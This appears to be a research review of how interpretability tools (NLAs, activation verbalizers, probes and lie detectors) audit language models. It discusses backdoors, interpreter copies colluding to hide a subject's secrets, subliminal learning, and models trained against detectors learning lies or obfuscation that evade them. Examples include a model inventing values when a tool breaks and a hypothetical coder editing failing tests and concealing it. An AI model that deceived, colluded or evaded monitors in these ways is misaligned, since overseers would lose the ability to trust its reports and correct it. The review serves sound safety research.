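In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested a more everyday kind of dishonesty. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the cases in which, over 24 attempts, the model reliably made up the missing value without disclosing it. The NLA wrote 48 explanations of the average activation around the end of the invented value. A judge looked in them for signs that the model represented the information as false, such as one explanation's mention of "mock license records".

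This test has two advantages over the secret-word models. Nobody had trained Qwen3-8B to hide anything, and because the tool was broken, the model must have invented the value. On transcripts without an invention, only about 1% of explanations falsely reported one.

But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing decline to use the test to compare NLAs. The word "mock" is also ambiguous. It may describe the task, which was artificial, rather than the subject's knowledge that it was making something up. One could test this by having a working tool return the same value in the same artificial setting. If "mock" still appeared, it would describe the setting.

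Even with a false-alarm rate of 1% per explanation, an honest transcript with 48 independent explanations would have a 38% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Auditors should therefore look at the share of explanations that are suspicious, not at the most incriminating one.

Wider windows helped as long as they stayed within the invented passage, because explanations mentioned the invention about equally often throughout it. But for secret words, averaging over more tokens made the results worse, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the reply. An auditor who doesn't know what a subject is hiding can't know in advance how wide a window to use.

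### Things a subject leaves out without hiding them

An interpreter should also be able to report things that the subject isn't concealing. If it misses many of those, then finding nothing concealed in a suspicious subject is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

Bazzani and Mossing report one encouraging result, in which Qwen3-8B guessed the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. It was more accurate when given NLA explanations than when given the text itself, with almost all of 32 ways of asking. The explanations revealed information that the model had encoded but couldn't report when asked. However, the clues were all in the text, and Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a good reader of the text would have been more useful here than an interpreter.

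Bazzani and Mossing had less success in finding out why a model gave a wrong answer. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked, and asked whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of NLA training, and none of the improved designs clearly helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for audits, because asking about a model's motive often means asking what it would have done in other circumstances.

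Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, asked open models to answer competition maths problems immediately, so that any working had to happen internally. They read the NLA's explanation at the last token before the answer, and concluded that NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" surface such reasoning. The explanation indicated a particular mistake with reasonable clarity for only two of Gemma-3-27B's 763 wrong answers.

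One of the two looks impressive at first. Gemma was asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n - 1$ and $2^n + 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma said 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When Hu and Greenblatt removed this idea from the explanation and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

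But Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake without seeing the explanation. Across 65 promising problems, steering with the problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, while steering with an edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Almost any edit seems to have worked about equally well, so successful steering on these problems was no evidence that the explanation had found the real mistake.

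The interpreter may not be entirely at fault, because Gemma may not have computed its answer by the layer the NLA reads. In a tentative check, probes at that layer predicted the answer no better than always guessing that it starts with 1.

### Content that can't be put into words

A model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, may be unable to state the trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether NLAs would detect content that a model cannot put into words. An interpreter that starts as a copy of that model might at first be unable to state the trigger either.

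It is hard to tell unverbalizable content from content that the verbalizer merely leaves out. Bazzani and Mossing list three ordinary reasons why an explanation might lack useful information: the information isn't in the activation, training doesn't reward mentioning it, or the verbalizer hasn't learned to mention it yet. The second reason could easily apply to a backdoor. If the trigger accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out would lower the NLA's FVE by at most 0.001, so training would give the verbalizer almost no reason to mention it. Bazzani and Mossing saw something like this later in training, when explanations became less informative about maths methods and the periods of books while reconstruction kept improving.

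A direct test would be to reward a verbalizer for naming the triggers of some backdoored models, then try it on others with different triggers. If it could name the new triggers, that would mean the content was expressible and ordinary NLA training had failed to elicit it. If it repeatedly failed on models where a probe easily finds the trigger, that would be evidence that the content can't be put into words.

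The Anthropic team says that this limit doesn't appear to have been a barrier in its audits so far. I don't find that very reassuring, because if an NLA failed to express something important, the auditors would notice only if another method found it.

### Whom the subjects were hiding it from

The main objection to all this evidence is that none of these subjects is known to have been under pressure to mislead an interpreter.

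| Subject | Who didn't get the truth | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 variant | Users | Training to conceal its motive |
| Secret-word models | Users | Training to hint at a word without saying it |
| Opus 4.6 | Readers of its output | None known |
| Mythos Preview | A presumed grader | Possibly reward for appearing to follow the instructions |
| Qwen3-8B | The user who set the task | A tendency to make up missing values |

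These subjects had at most a reason to keep something out of their text, and as far as is known, nothing rewarded them for keeping it out of their activations. Hiding something in text may require a model to represent it clearly. For example, a model has to keep track of the moon to hint at it or to avoid the word. The cases therefore show that a secret missing from the output can still be readable inside the model. They provide very little evidence about a subject that had learned to change its activations.

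The evidence is relevant to most production models, which, as far as anyone knows, haven't been under such pressure either. It is much less relevant to the subject auditors worry about most, one that represents the fact that someone is reading its activations and acts on that information.

Concealment that results from a developer's choices would be more natural than a planted secret. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested censored Chinese models, but the oracle had learned the facts in its own training, so the test couldn't show whether it read them from the models' activations. An interpreter from another model family would have the same problem, because the facts are public and most language models have learned them.

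Researchers could run a simple first test of the objection on the secret-word models. They would tell one model in its prompt that another model will read its activations to find the word, and give an identical copy an equally long prompt about something else. If the verbalizer named the word much less often for the first model, and a probe still found the word in that model's activations, then the model would have made itself harder to read without being trained to. If the verbalizer named the word about as often for both, that would be weaker evidence, because these models are small and may lack the ability.

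## Whether copies of one model would collude or share blind spots

A subject that wanted to keep a secret from auditors could try to make its activations harder to read. If its interpreter is a copy, it might not need to, because the copy could read the secret and leave it out of the explanation. Anthropic's NLAs use copies or earlier versions of the subject as both verbalizer and reconstructor, so this possibility matters in practice. The argument that copies would collude has four premises:

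1. The shared weights carry an aim that a false report would serve.
2. The interpreter recognises that it is in a position to serve that aim.
3. The two models can coordinate, either by a signal or by reasoning alike.
4. The disposition to mislead survives the training that turns a copy into an interpreter.

The argument fails if any one of these four claims is false. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%, though nobody knows the real chances. Shared blind spots require much less, because two copies can make the same mistake without intending to, exchanging signals or being aware of each other.

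### An aim that both copies would serve

Copies of a model may seek different outcomes, because an aim can refer to the model that has it. Suppose training has taught a model to seek a high score on its current task. The subject scores well by satisfying a user or a grader, while the verbalizer scores well by helping the reconstructor. A verbalizer with this aim has no reason to help the subject hide anything and could lose reward by doing so.

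However, copies may well share an aim about the world, such as having their developer keep the model in service, and a report that hid the subject's plan would then serve them both. The first premise therefore requires a misaligned subject whose aim extends beyond the current task and stays active while the model is describing vectors instead of talking to a user.

Most of the motives that researchers have planted don't meet this condition. The Haiku 3.5 variant put chocolate in recipes because it thought reward models gave chocolate higher scores, and a false report about its motives wouldn't get more chocolate in. Such a report might protect the habit from retraining, but only a model that cared about its own future behaviour would lie for that reason. Whether any production model has an aim that meets the condition is unknown, and audits are meant in part to find out.

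### Recognising the situation and coordinating

An NLA's verbalizer can tell from its prompt that it is interpreting a model, because the prompt addresses it as "a meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation into activation vectors". But the prompt doesn't identify the model that produced the vector. To collude, the verbalizer would have to infer from a single vector that this model is a copy of itself and that the vector contains something worth hiding. The reconstructor has even less information, because its prompt presents the explanation as a text to summarise and doesn't mention a model.

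The experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't test whether a verbalizer recognises its own copy, but a small change to the prompt could. Researchers could give the verbalizer the same activations in every run, taken from a subject with a planted secret, and tell it in some runs that they came from a copy of itself and in others that they came from an unrelated model. If the verbalizer mentioned the secret less often when it was told it was reading a copy, but mentioned harmless facts equally often, that would be evidence for the second premise.

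For the third premise, any signal from the subject to the interpreter would have to pass through the activation. The subject would need enough control over its activations to produce a pattern that meant "leave this out", and the interpreter would need to read it that way. The subject can't learn such a signal during NLA training because its weights are frozen. But copies might not need to learn one, because both could default to the same pattern.

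Copies might also coordinate without any signal. If two copies face exactly the same decision, each can treat its own choice as good evidence of what the other will choose. But a subject and its interpreter face different decisions, since the subject is answering a user while the interpreter has been given a vector to describe. Identical weights can produce very different behaviour on different prompts, so the subject's choice to conceal something is weaker evidence of what the interpreter will choose than it would be if both faced the same decision.

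Coordination may also be unnecessary. A subject might leave something out of its answer for reasons unrelated to any interpreter, and an interpreter with the same aim could complete the concealment on its own by not mentioning it. This would still count as collusion, because together they would keep the truth from the auditor, even though the subject wouldn't know the interpreter existed. The third premise is therefore the easiest to satisfy, and the argument depends more on the other three.

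### Whether a verbalizer would report honestly

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the main argument against the fourth premise. A verbalizer is rewarded for encoding the activation as completely as it can, regardless of what its subject would disclose. If the activation contains a suspicion, omitting the suspicion should make the reconstruction worse and lower the reward. Training should therefore push even a copy of a dishonest model towards reporting what it reads.

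The researchers say only that verbalizers "may report honestly", which seems about right. In one supporting case, the hidden-objective audit, a verbalizer that started from the concealing model still described that model's motive. But the incentive to report honestly could fail in at least three ways.

Reversing a single claim in an NLA's explanation usually has almost no effect on the reconstruction, so omitting one probably has little effect too. Omitting a secret that dominates the activation would make the reconstruction much worse, but omitting a passing suspicion might not.

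Reinforcement learning also has trouble correcting a habit that the model almost never breaks. Suppose the verbalizer mentions the secret with probability $p$, and mentioning it earns an extra reward of $\Delta$. If a single adjustable number $\theta$ sets $p$ through the usual logistic function, the expected reward $R$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

At $p = 0.5$ the rate is $0.25\Delta$. At $p = 0.001$ it is about $0.001\Delta$, which is 250 times smaller. With the latter $p$, if training sampled eight explanations for each activation, the chance that any of them mentioned the secret would be 0.8%. A copy that often omitted the secret would soon learn to mention it, but one that almost always omitted it could go through much of its training with little pressure to change.

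The warm start doesn't have this problem, because supervised training gives the verbalizer examples to imitate, so it doesn't have to produce the right text on its own first. But the examples are another model's summaries of ordinary documents. They teach the verbalizer to describe themes and likely continuations, and contain none of the subject's secrets. It is uncertain whether the general habit of describing everything would extend to a secret.

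The reconstructor could also supply what the verbalizer leaves out. Suppose the subject reads the blackmail scenario about Kyle, and its activation encodes a suspicion that the scenario is a test. The verbalizer describes Kyle, the affair and the retirement, but not the suspicion. Because the reconstructor began as a copy of the subject's earlier layers, the description may lead it to include the same suspicion in the rebuilt activation. Training would then not penalize the verbalizer for the omission, even without any intent to hide the suspicion.

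Researchers could check for this by adding the missing suspicion to the explanation and measuring how much the reconstruction improves. They would then repeat the test with a reconstructor built from an unrelated model. If the addition helped the unrelated reconstructor much more, the copy had probably been inferring the suspicion even when the explanation left it out.

### Whether an aim could return through unrelated data

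An auditor could weaken the collusion argument by starting the interpreter from a snapshot that the developer saved before the subject acquired its aim. The interpreter would then start without the aim that might lead it to collude. This only works if the interpreter's own training doesn't give it the same aim, which may be possible through *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can pass between language models with a common origin through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

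*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment and investigates when it works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model, which never sees the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

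They found that the effect depends on how the student learns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. For a Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher favored wolves, 8.9% of answers contained "wolf" before training. After training, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank with the strongest effect differed between animals, and "dolphin" showed no effect at any rank. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

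The prompt mattered as much. A student trained at rank 8 under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The student had the same weights in all three tests, so the result also illustrates why a copy serving as the interpreter may not act on an aim that is obvious when the model is the subject.

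These findings suggest that subliminal learning can easily fail to pass an aim to an interpreter, but they may overstate the protection. An interpreter is normally trained and used with the same prompt, and the effect was usually strongest when the prompt stayed the same. Nief and colleagues also can't explain why Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transmission in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The effect may therefore be an "artifact" only in the open models.

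Some interpreters learn from text that other models wrote. An NLA's verbalizer first learns from Opus 4.5's summaries, and its reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's explanations. If the writer and the learner had a common origin, a trait might pass from one to the other through harmless-looking text. But Nief and colleagues' main experiments concern simple preferences, and a fondness for wolves is much simpler than a disposition to hide certain facts from auditors.

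Developers who are worried about subliminal learning could also use full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 with full fine-tuning and 76.0 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning takes more computing power, but if this result holds elsewhere, it won't make the explanations worse. That model may not have needed the precaution, since Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

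### Drexler's case that collusion is hard to sustain

Some researchers doubt that AI systems can usefully check one another, because the systems might collude against the people who rely on them. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can avoid this. His later *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that disrupt it. He argues that useful systems tend to have the conditions that disrupt collusion anyway. Someone who wants good answers will ask several different models, appoint different critics, and give each only the information it needs, so any one critic could expose a deception.

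Drexler has large collections of specialised systems in mind. An NLA built from copies has some of his helpful conditions but lacks others.

| Condition that helps collusion | Position in an NLA built from copies |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Present: one verbalizer and one reconstructor |
| Success even if some actors refuse | Absent: a verbalizer that reports the secret ends the concealment |
| Similar histories and objectives | Mixed: the models have the same origin but different training rewards |
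| Free communication | Absent: the verbalizer receives one vector and writes a short text |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Present in training, absent in ordinary use |
| Common knowledge of all this | Probably absent: the prompts don't mention copies |

The restrictions on information survive when the systems are identical, and so does the difference in rewards. What disappears is the protection that comes from diversity, and adding more copies doesn't restore it. Suppose an auditor asks ten reviewers to check a report, and each has a 50% chance of joining a cover-up. If they decide independently, all ten will join about 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, all ten will join 50% of the time. Even a 20% chance that they all decide alike gives

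$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.10$$

or about 100 times the risk with independent reviewers.

A common objection to Drexler is that sufficiently capable systems would find a way to cooperate whenever they all stood to gain, whatever obstacles their designers had set up. Each might cooperate if it predicted that the others would too. This objection applies most easily to copies of one model, because a copy can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

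But a copy needs to know that the others are copies and what situation they are in, and designers can often withhold that information. Drexler also claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so a single pair that colluded would show that its designers had chosen a bad arrangement but wouldn't refute him. His argument gives relatively little support to an auditor who relies on one verbalizer and one reconstructor from the same model.

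### Evidence that a model explains itself better

Researchers have a good reason to use copies despite these risks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The subject model stays frozen while an explainer, which may start as a copy of it, learns from the results of existing interpretability methods.

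The largest test used Llama-3.1-8B as the subject. Explainers received a feature's direction in place of a word and learned to write its label. The first score below is a judge's rating of how well the explainers' labels matched reference labels for unseen features. The second is a simulator's correlation score, multiplied by 100, on a harder test that used whole activations, a type of input the explainers hadn't seen in training.

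| Explainer | Match with reference labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject's own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a fine-tuned version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (a different family) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prepared connection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random connection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
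| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy did much better than Qwen3-8B on whole activations, and better than a related model almost nine times its size. It also needed fewer examples, reaching 89% of its final score on whole activations with 0.8% of the training data, compared with 46% for Qwen3-8B.

The advantage doesn't depend on having exactly the same weights, since Llama-3-8B did about as well as the subject's own copy. The researchers think it depends on how similar the two models' activations are. The 70B results support this. The 70B explainer's activations are a different size from the subject's, so a learned linear map has to convert the subject's vectors before the explainer can read them. Preparing this map in advance raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which closed more than half the gap to the copy. Qwen3-8B started with a random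 map, so better preparation might reduce its disadvantage too.

In two other tests, the explainer predicted how an intervention would affect the subject's answer, this time with Qwen3-8B as the subject. In the first, researchers replaced some of the subject's activations with those from a different sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of" instead of "Paris is the capital of". As the explainer, Qwen3-8B got the whole prediction right 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%. In the second, the explainer predicted how removing a hint would affect the subject's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen3-8B scored 83.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%.

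In the test with hints, the explainer received only the text of the question, not the subject's activations. The copy's larger lead there presumably came from sharing the subject's habits, which let it estimate from its own reaction how the subject would react to the hint. This ability is useful for an audit, but it would also let copies coordinate by reasoning alike.

The advantage appeared only after training. Without this training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted its own behaviour only 5.0% of the time in the first test and 8.9% in the second, and it rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. The researchers warn that training models to understand themselves could make them better at deceiving people, and that important explanations still need checking by other methods.

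None of these tests gave the explainer anything to gain from a false answer. They show that a copy can explain a model better, but not whether it would do so when the truth was damaging.

### Evidence that models share mistakes

If a checker makes the same mistakes as the interpreter, it will approve them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied how often language models make the same mistakes and how this affects their judgements of one another.

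They build on an older measure called error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share one would expect from their accuracies alone. Then

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. Suppose that two models with this accuracy actually agree on 94% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Then $k$ is about 0.67, and the models are both wrong on 7% of the questions. A checker this similar to the interpreter would repeat 70% of its mistakes, whereas an independent checker with the same accuracy would repeat 10%. An exact copy that received the same information and answered without randomness would repeat all of them.

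Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, has the same structure but also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong option. They had 9 judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used CAPA to measure how similar each pair of models was, based on their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions.

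Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84 across judges. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other and deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

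A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the mistake as correct, even if the two aren't colluding. Excluding copies as judges wouldn't completely solve this problem, because judges were also biased towards other models that made similar mistakes. But the evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues point out that to establish a cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

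Unrelated models may also share more blind spots as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in the same group, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers don't know what causes it. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models of 2026.

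The same study found that differences between models can help in training as well as in checking. When a small model labelled data for a larger one, the larger model usually improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand, presumably because the labels contained information it lacked. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

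These experiments concern questions about the world, and reading activations is a different skill. Two models might share misconceptions about chemistry but make unrelated mistakes when reading activations, or the reverse. To find out, researchers could have several interpreters explain the same activations from a subject with planted facts and calculate $k$ for each pair. If two copies of one model had a much higher $k$ than two unrelated interpreters with similar accuracy, a copy's checks would be much less informative than one would expect from its accuracy.

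### Three interpreters for one subject

As an interpreter, a copy of the model has better access than an outside model but is less independent. Suppose a coding model learned late in training to edit failing tests so that they pass, and to hide this from users. An auditor has the model's activations from the moment of an edit and wants to know what it was doing.

The auditor could insert an activation into an untouched copy and ask for a description. This copy has all the subject's aims, and no further training has rewarded it for reporting what it reads. It is also unreliable. The untrained Llama scored 43.3 on whole activations, counting only the best of five attempts, and 40.1 on feature labels, compared with 76.2 after training. An untouched copy therefore poses most of the risk of collusion but lacks most of the benefit in access. It could still be useful as a control. If it mentioned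 the edited tests as readily as harmless facts, the subject's secrecy towards users evidently didn't extend to describing activations.

A retrained copy reads better, and its training may have rewarded it for honesty. How much withholding would cancel its advantage? In the test with replaced activations, the copy was right 64.0% of the time and the outsider 54.1%. If these rates also applied to secrets, and the copy withheld a share $w$ of the ones it could read, it would still report more than the outsider as long as

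$$0.640\,(1-w) > 0.541$$

which means that $w$ must be below about 15%. The figures from the test with hints give a limit of about 30%. A copy that was really colluding would presumably withhold nearly everything that mattered, so its better access is only enough to make up for occasional reticence.

An earlier snapshot of the subject may be a better interpreter than a copy of the final model. Llama-3-8B explained its successor about as well as the successor's own copy did, and a snapshot from before the subject learned to edit tests would have no such habit to hide. But to choose such a snapshot, the auditor would need to know roughly when the habit appeared. A snapshot also doesn't protect against an aim that arose early in training, and it is likely to share many of the subject's ordinary mistakes.

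An unrelated model can't inherit an aim from the subject's training, but it might have acquired a similar one in its own. Developers may well train coding models on similar tasks, so it could also have learned to edit tests. It would probably be worse than a copy at reading the subject's activations, and if it were very capable, it might overlook some of the same things. It can still help without reading activations, by comparing the copy's claims with the transcript, running the code and looking for edited tests.

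If the auditor can use both a retrained copy of the subject and an outside model as interpreters, comparing them can help test whether the copy is withholding facts. The copy should do better than the outside model on harmless facts. If that advantage disappeared on sensitive facts that a fresh probe could still find in the activations, the copy might be withholding them, or its safety training might be making it cautious. If both interpreters missed a fact that the probe found, a shared blind spot would be more likely than collusion, because the outside model has no obvious reason to protect the subject.

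## What happens when a model is trained on its interpreter's verdict

Most of the subjects described so far were not trained on what an interpreter found in their activations, so their training gave them no reason to be hard to read. A developer can change that by making a detector's verdict part of the training signal. For example, if a probe seems to show that a model suspects it is being tested, the developer could penalise the model every time the probe fires. This penalty could affect things the model never writes down. But it would also reward any change that stops the probe from firing, even if the model still suspects a test.

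A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, a general problem known as Goodhart's law. Researchers have mostly studied it with probes, because a probe returns a number that training can use directly. An interpreter that writes text could be used the same way if a judge model turned its explanations into a score.

### Why a quiet detector is ambiguous

Suppose a probe for dishonesty flags 40% of a model's answers before training and 1% afterwards. The model may have become honest. It may still be lying in a way the probe no longer detects, which is evasion as defined earlier. Or the probe may have become less accurate, because further training shifts a model's activations even when nothing rewards the model for hiding.

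| Result | Unwanted behaviour | Old detector | Newly fitted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has gone | Absent | Rarely fires | Still recognises labelled examples of it |
| The model evades the detector | Present | Rarely fires | Finds it, if the information is still readable |
| The detector is out of date | Present or absent | Unreliable in both directions | Works again |

To tell these apart, researchers have to measure the behaviour without the detector, for instance by comparing the model's answers with known facts, and fit a new detector to the trained model. A useful control is a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on the same data but without the detector's verdict. If the original detector fails on that copy too, ordinary drift is enough to explain the failure.

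### Choosing examples with a probe or penalising its output

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using an interpreter's verdict in training. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been through safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic online comments and fitted probes to detect when its responses were toxic.

Their first method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely. The model wrote five responses to each comment, and the probe picked the least toxic as the better response and the most toxic as the worse one. In another run, an ordinary text classifier picked the pairs for comparison.

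The second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a set of texts. The texts here were toxic comments, as if a developer wanted the information in an unfiltered web scrape without its tone. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probability of toxicity that the probe reads from activation $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The probe stayed fixed. In this method, training can move the activations in whatever direction lowers the probe's output. With DPO, the probe only chooses examples, and its output never appears in the loss.

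Wehner and Fritz then tested the trained models with held-out probes, which they had fitted beforehand and kept out of training, and with new probes fitted afterwards. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
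| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Toxicity remained detectable after both kinds of training against probes. With DPO, it stayed more detectable when a probe chose the pairs than when a text classifier did. Fine-tuning with a probe penalty showed no such advantage over fine-tuning without a probe, and the penalty barely reduced toxicity from its initial level of about 22%. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO favors keeping the features that separate good answers from bad ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

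The study is small, with one training run per condition. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three responses. It's also unclear how well the result carries over to deception, since anyone can recognise toxicity by reading the output.

A probe can also keep a high AUC but stop detecting toxic responses at its original threshold. Suppose toxic responses score 0.8 on a probe, harmless ones score 0.4, and the alarm goes off above 0.6. If training lowers every score by 0.3, the probe still ranks all the toxic responses above the harmless ones, so its AUC stays at 1, but the alarm never goes off. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened during fine-tuning, and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

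### Lie detectors in preference learning

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) makes the conditions for honesty clearer. The paper covers a way to spend less on human labellers. A probe checks each answer for lies. The answers it flags go to careful, expensive labellers, and the rest go to cheap ones, who prefer a plausible lie to a truth they don't like.

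The dataset has about 65,000 examples in which the context shows what is true. In one, an internal log records that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the model can admit or deny the incident.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that it catches. The probability that a labeller prefers the lie to the truth is

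$$P = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which comes to 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. If the detector catches 70% of lies, labellers will prefer the lie in about $0.7 \times 12\% + 0.3 \times 73\% \approx 30\%$ of pairs. A model that couldn't tell which lies would slip through should therefore learn to be honest.

The opposite happened with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that also trains some NLAs. When the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. GRPO lets the model try many answers and reinforces those that earn a high reward, so the model can find lies that the detector misses. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which gives the model far less opportunity to find such lies. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

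A better detector also reduced lying under GRPO. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 93% for a model whose detector caught 57%. The third condition was the KL penalty, which limits how far training can move a model's outputs from those of a reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

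These models learned to word their lies in ways the detector misjudged, not to hide anything in their activations. The detector always ran on the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so changing the trained model's own activations would not have affected the score. This makes the result a failure of the detector on unfamiliar lies rather than evasion in the strict sense. Many of the lies scored just under the alarm threshold and well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

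In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This result was hard to predict because a larger model gives a better probe but may also be better at exploiting the probe's mistakes.

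But 14% is high given that the detector misses only one lie in a hundred. The trained models may have moved towards the kinds of lie the detector misses. GPT-4o, which judged whether the answers were deceptive, may also have mislabelled some of the 14%. It had agreed with human labels 91% of the time in the earlier study.

Detectors trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged many more honest answers. At a detection rate of 90%, the original detector flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers, while detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements flagged 3.7% to 14%. For a Qwen model, those other detectors flagged 43% to 67%. A developer using them would have to send a large share of honest answers to the expensive labellers, which the detector is meant to avoid. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise spending money on representative training data for the detector before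 anything else.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) placed deception probes in the reinforcement learning loop. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, this can produce obfuscation, but a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough probe penalty prevents it. A heavier probe penalty may work because it leaves less room for partial hiding, even though it may also give the model more reason to hide. If cheating earns 1 point and the penalty is the probe's score times 2, cheating yields a net reward once the model gets the score below 0.5. If the multiplier is 10, the model has to get the score below 0.1, which may be harder to learn than honesty.

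Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other experiments in which language models learned to escape activation monitors when training directly rewarded them for it.

### Refitting the detector during training

A fixed probe is easy to evade because it checks the same direction throughout training. The obvious response is to refit the probe as the model changes, so that a method of evading it doesn't keep working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed and refitted probes.

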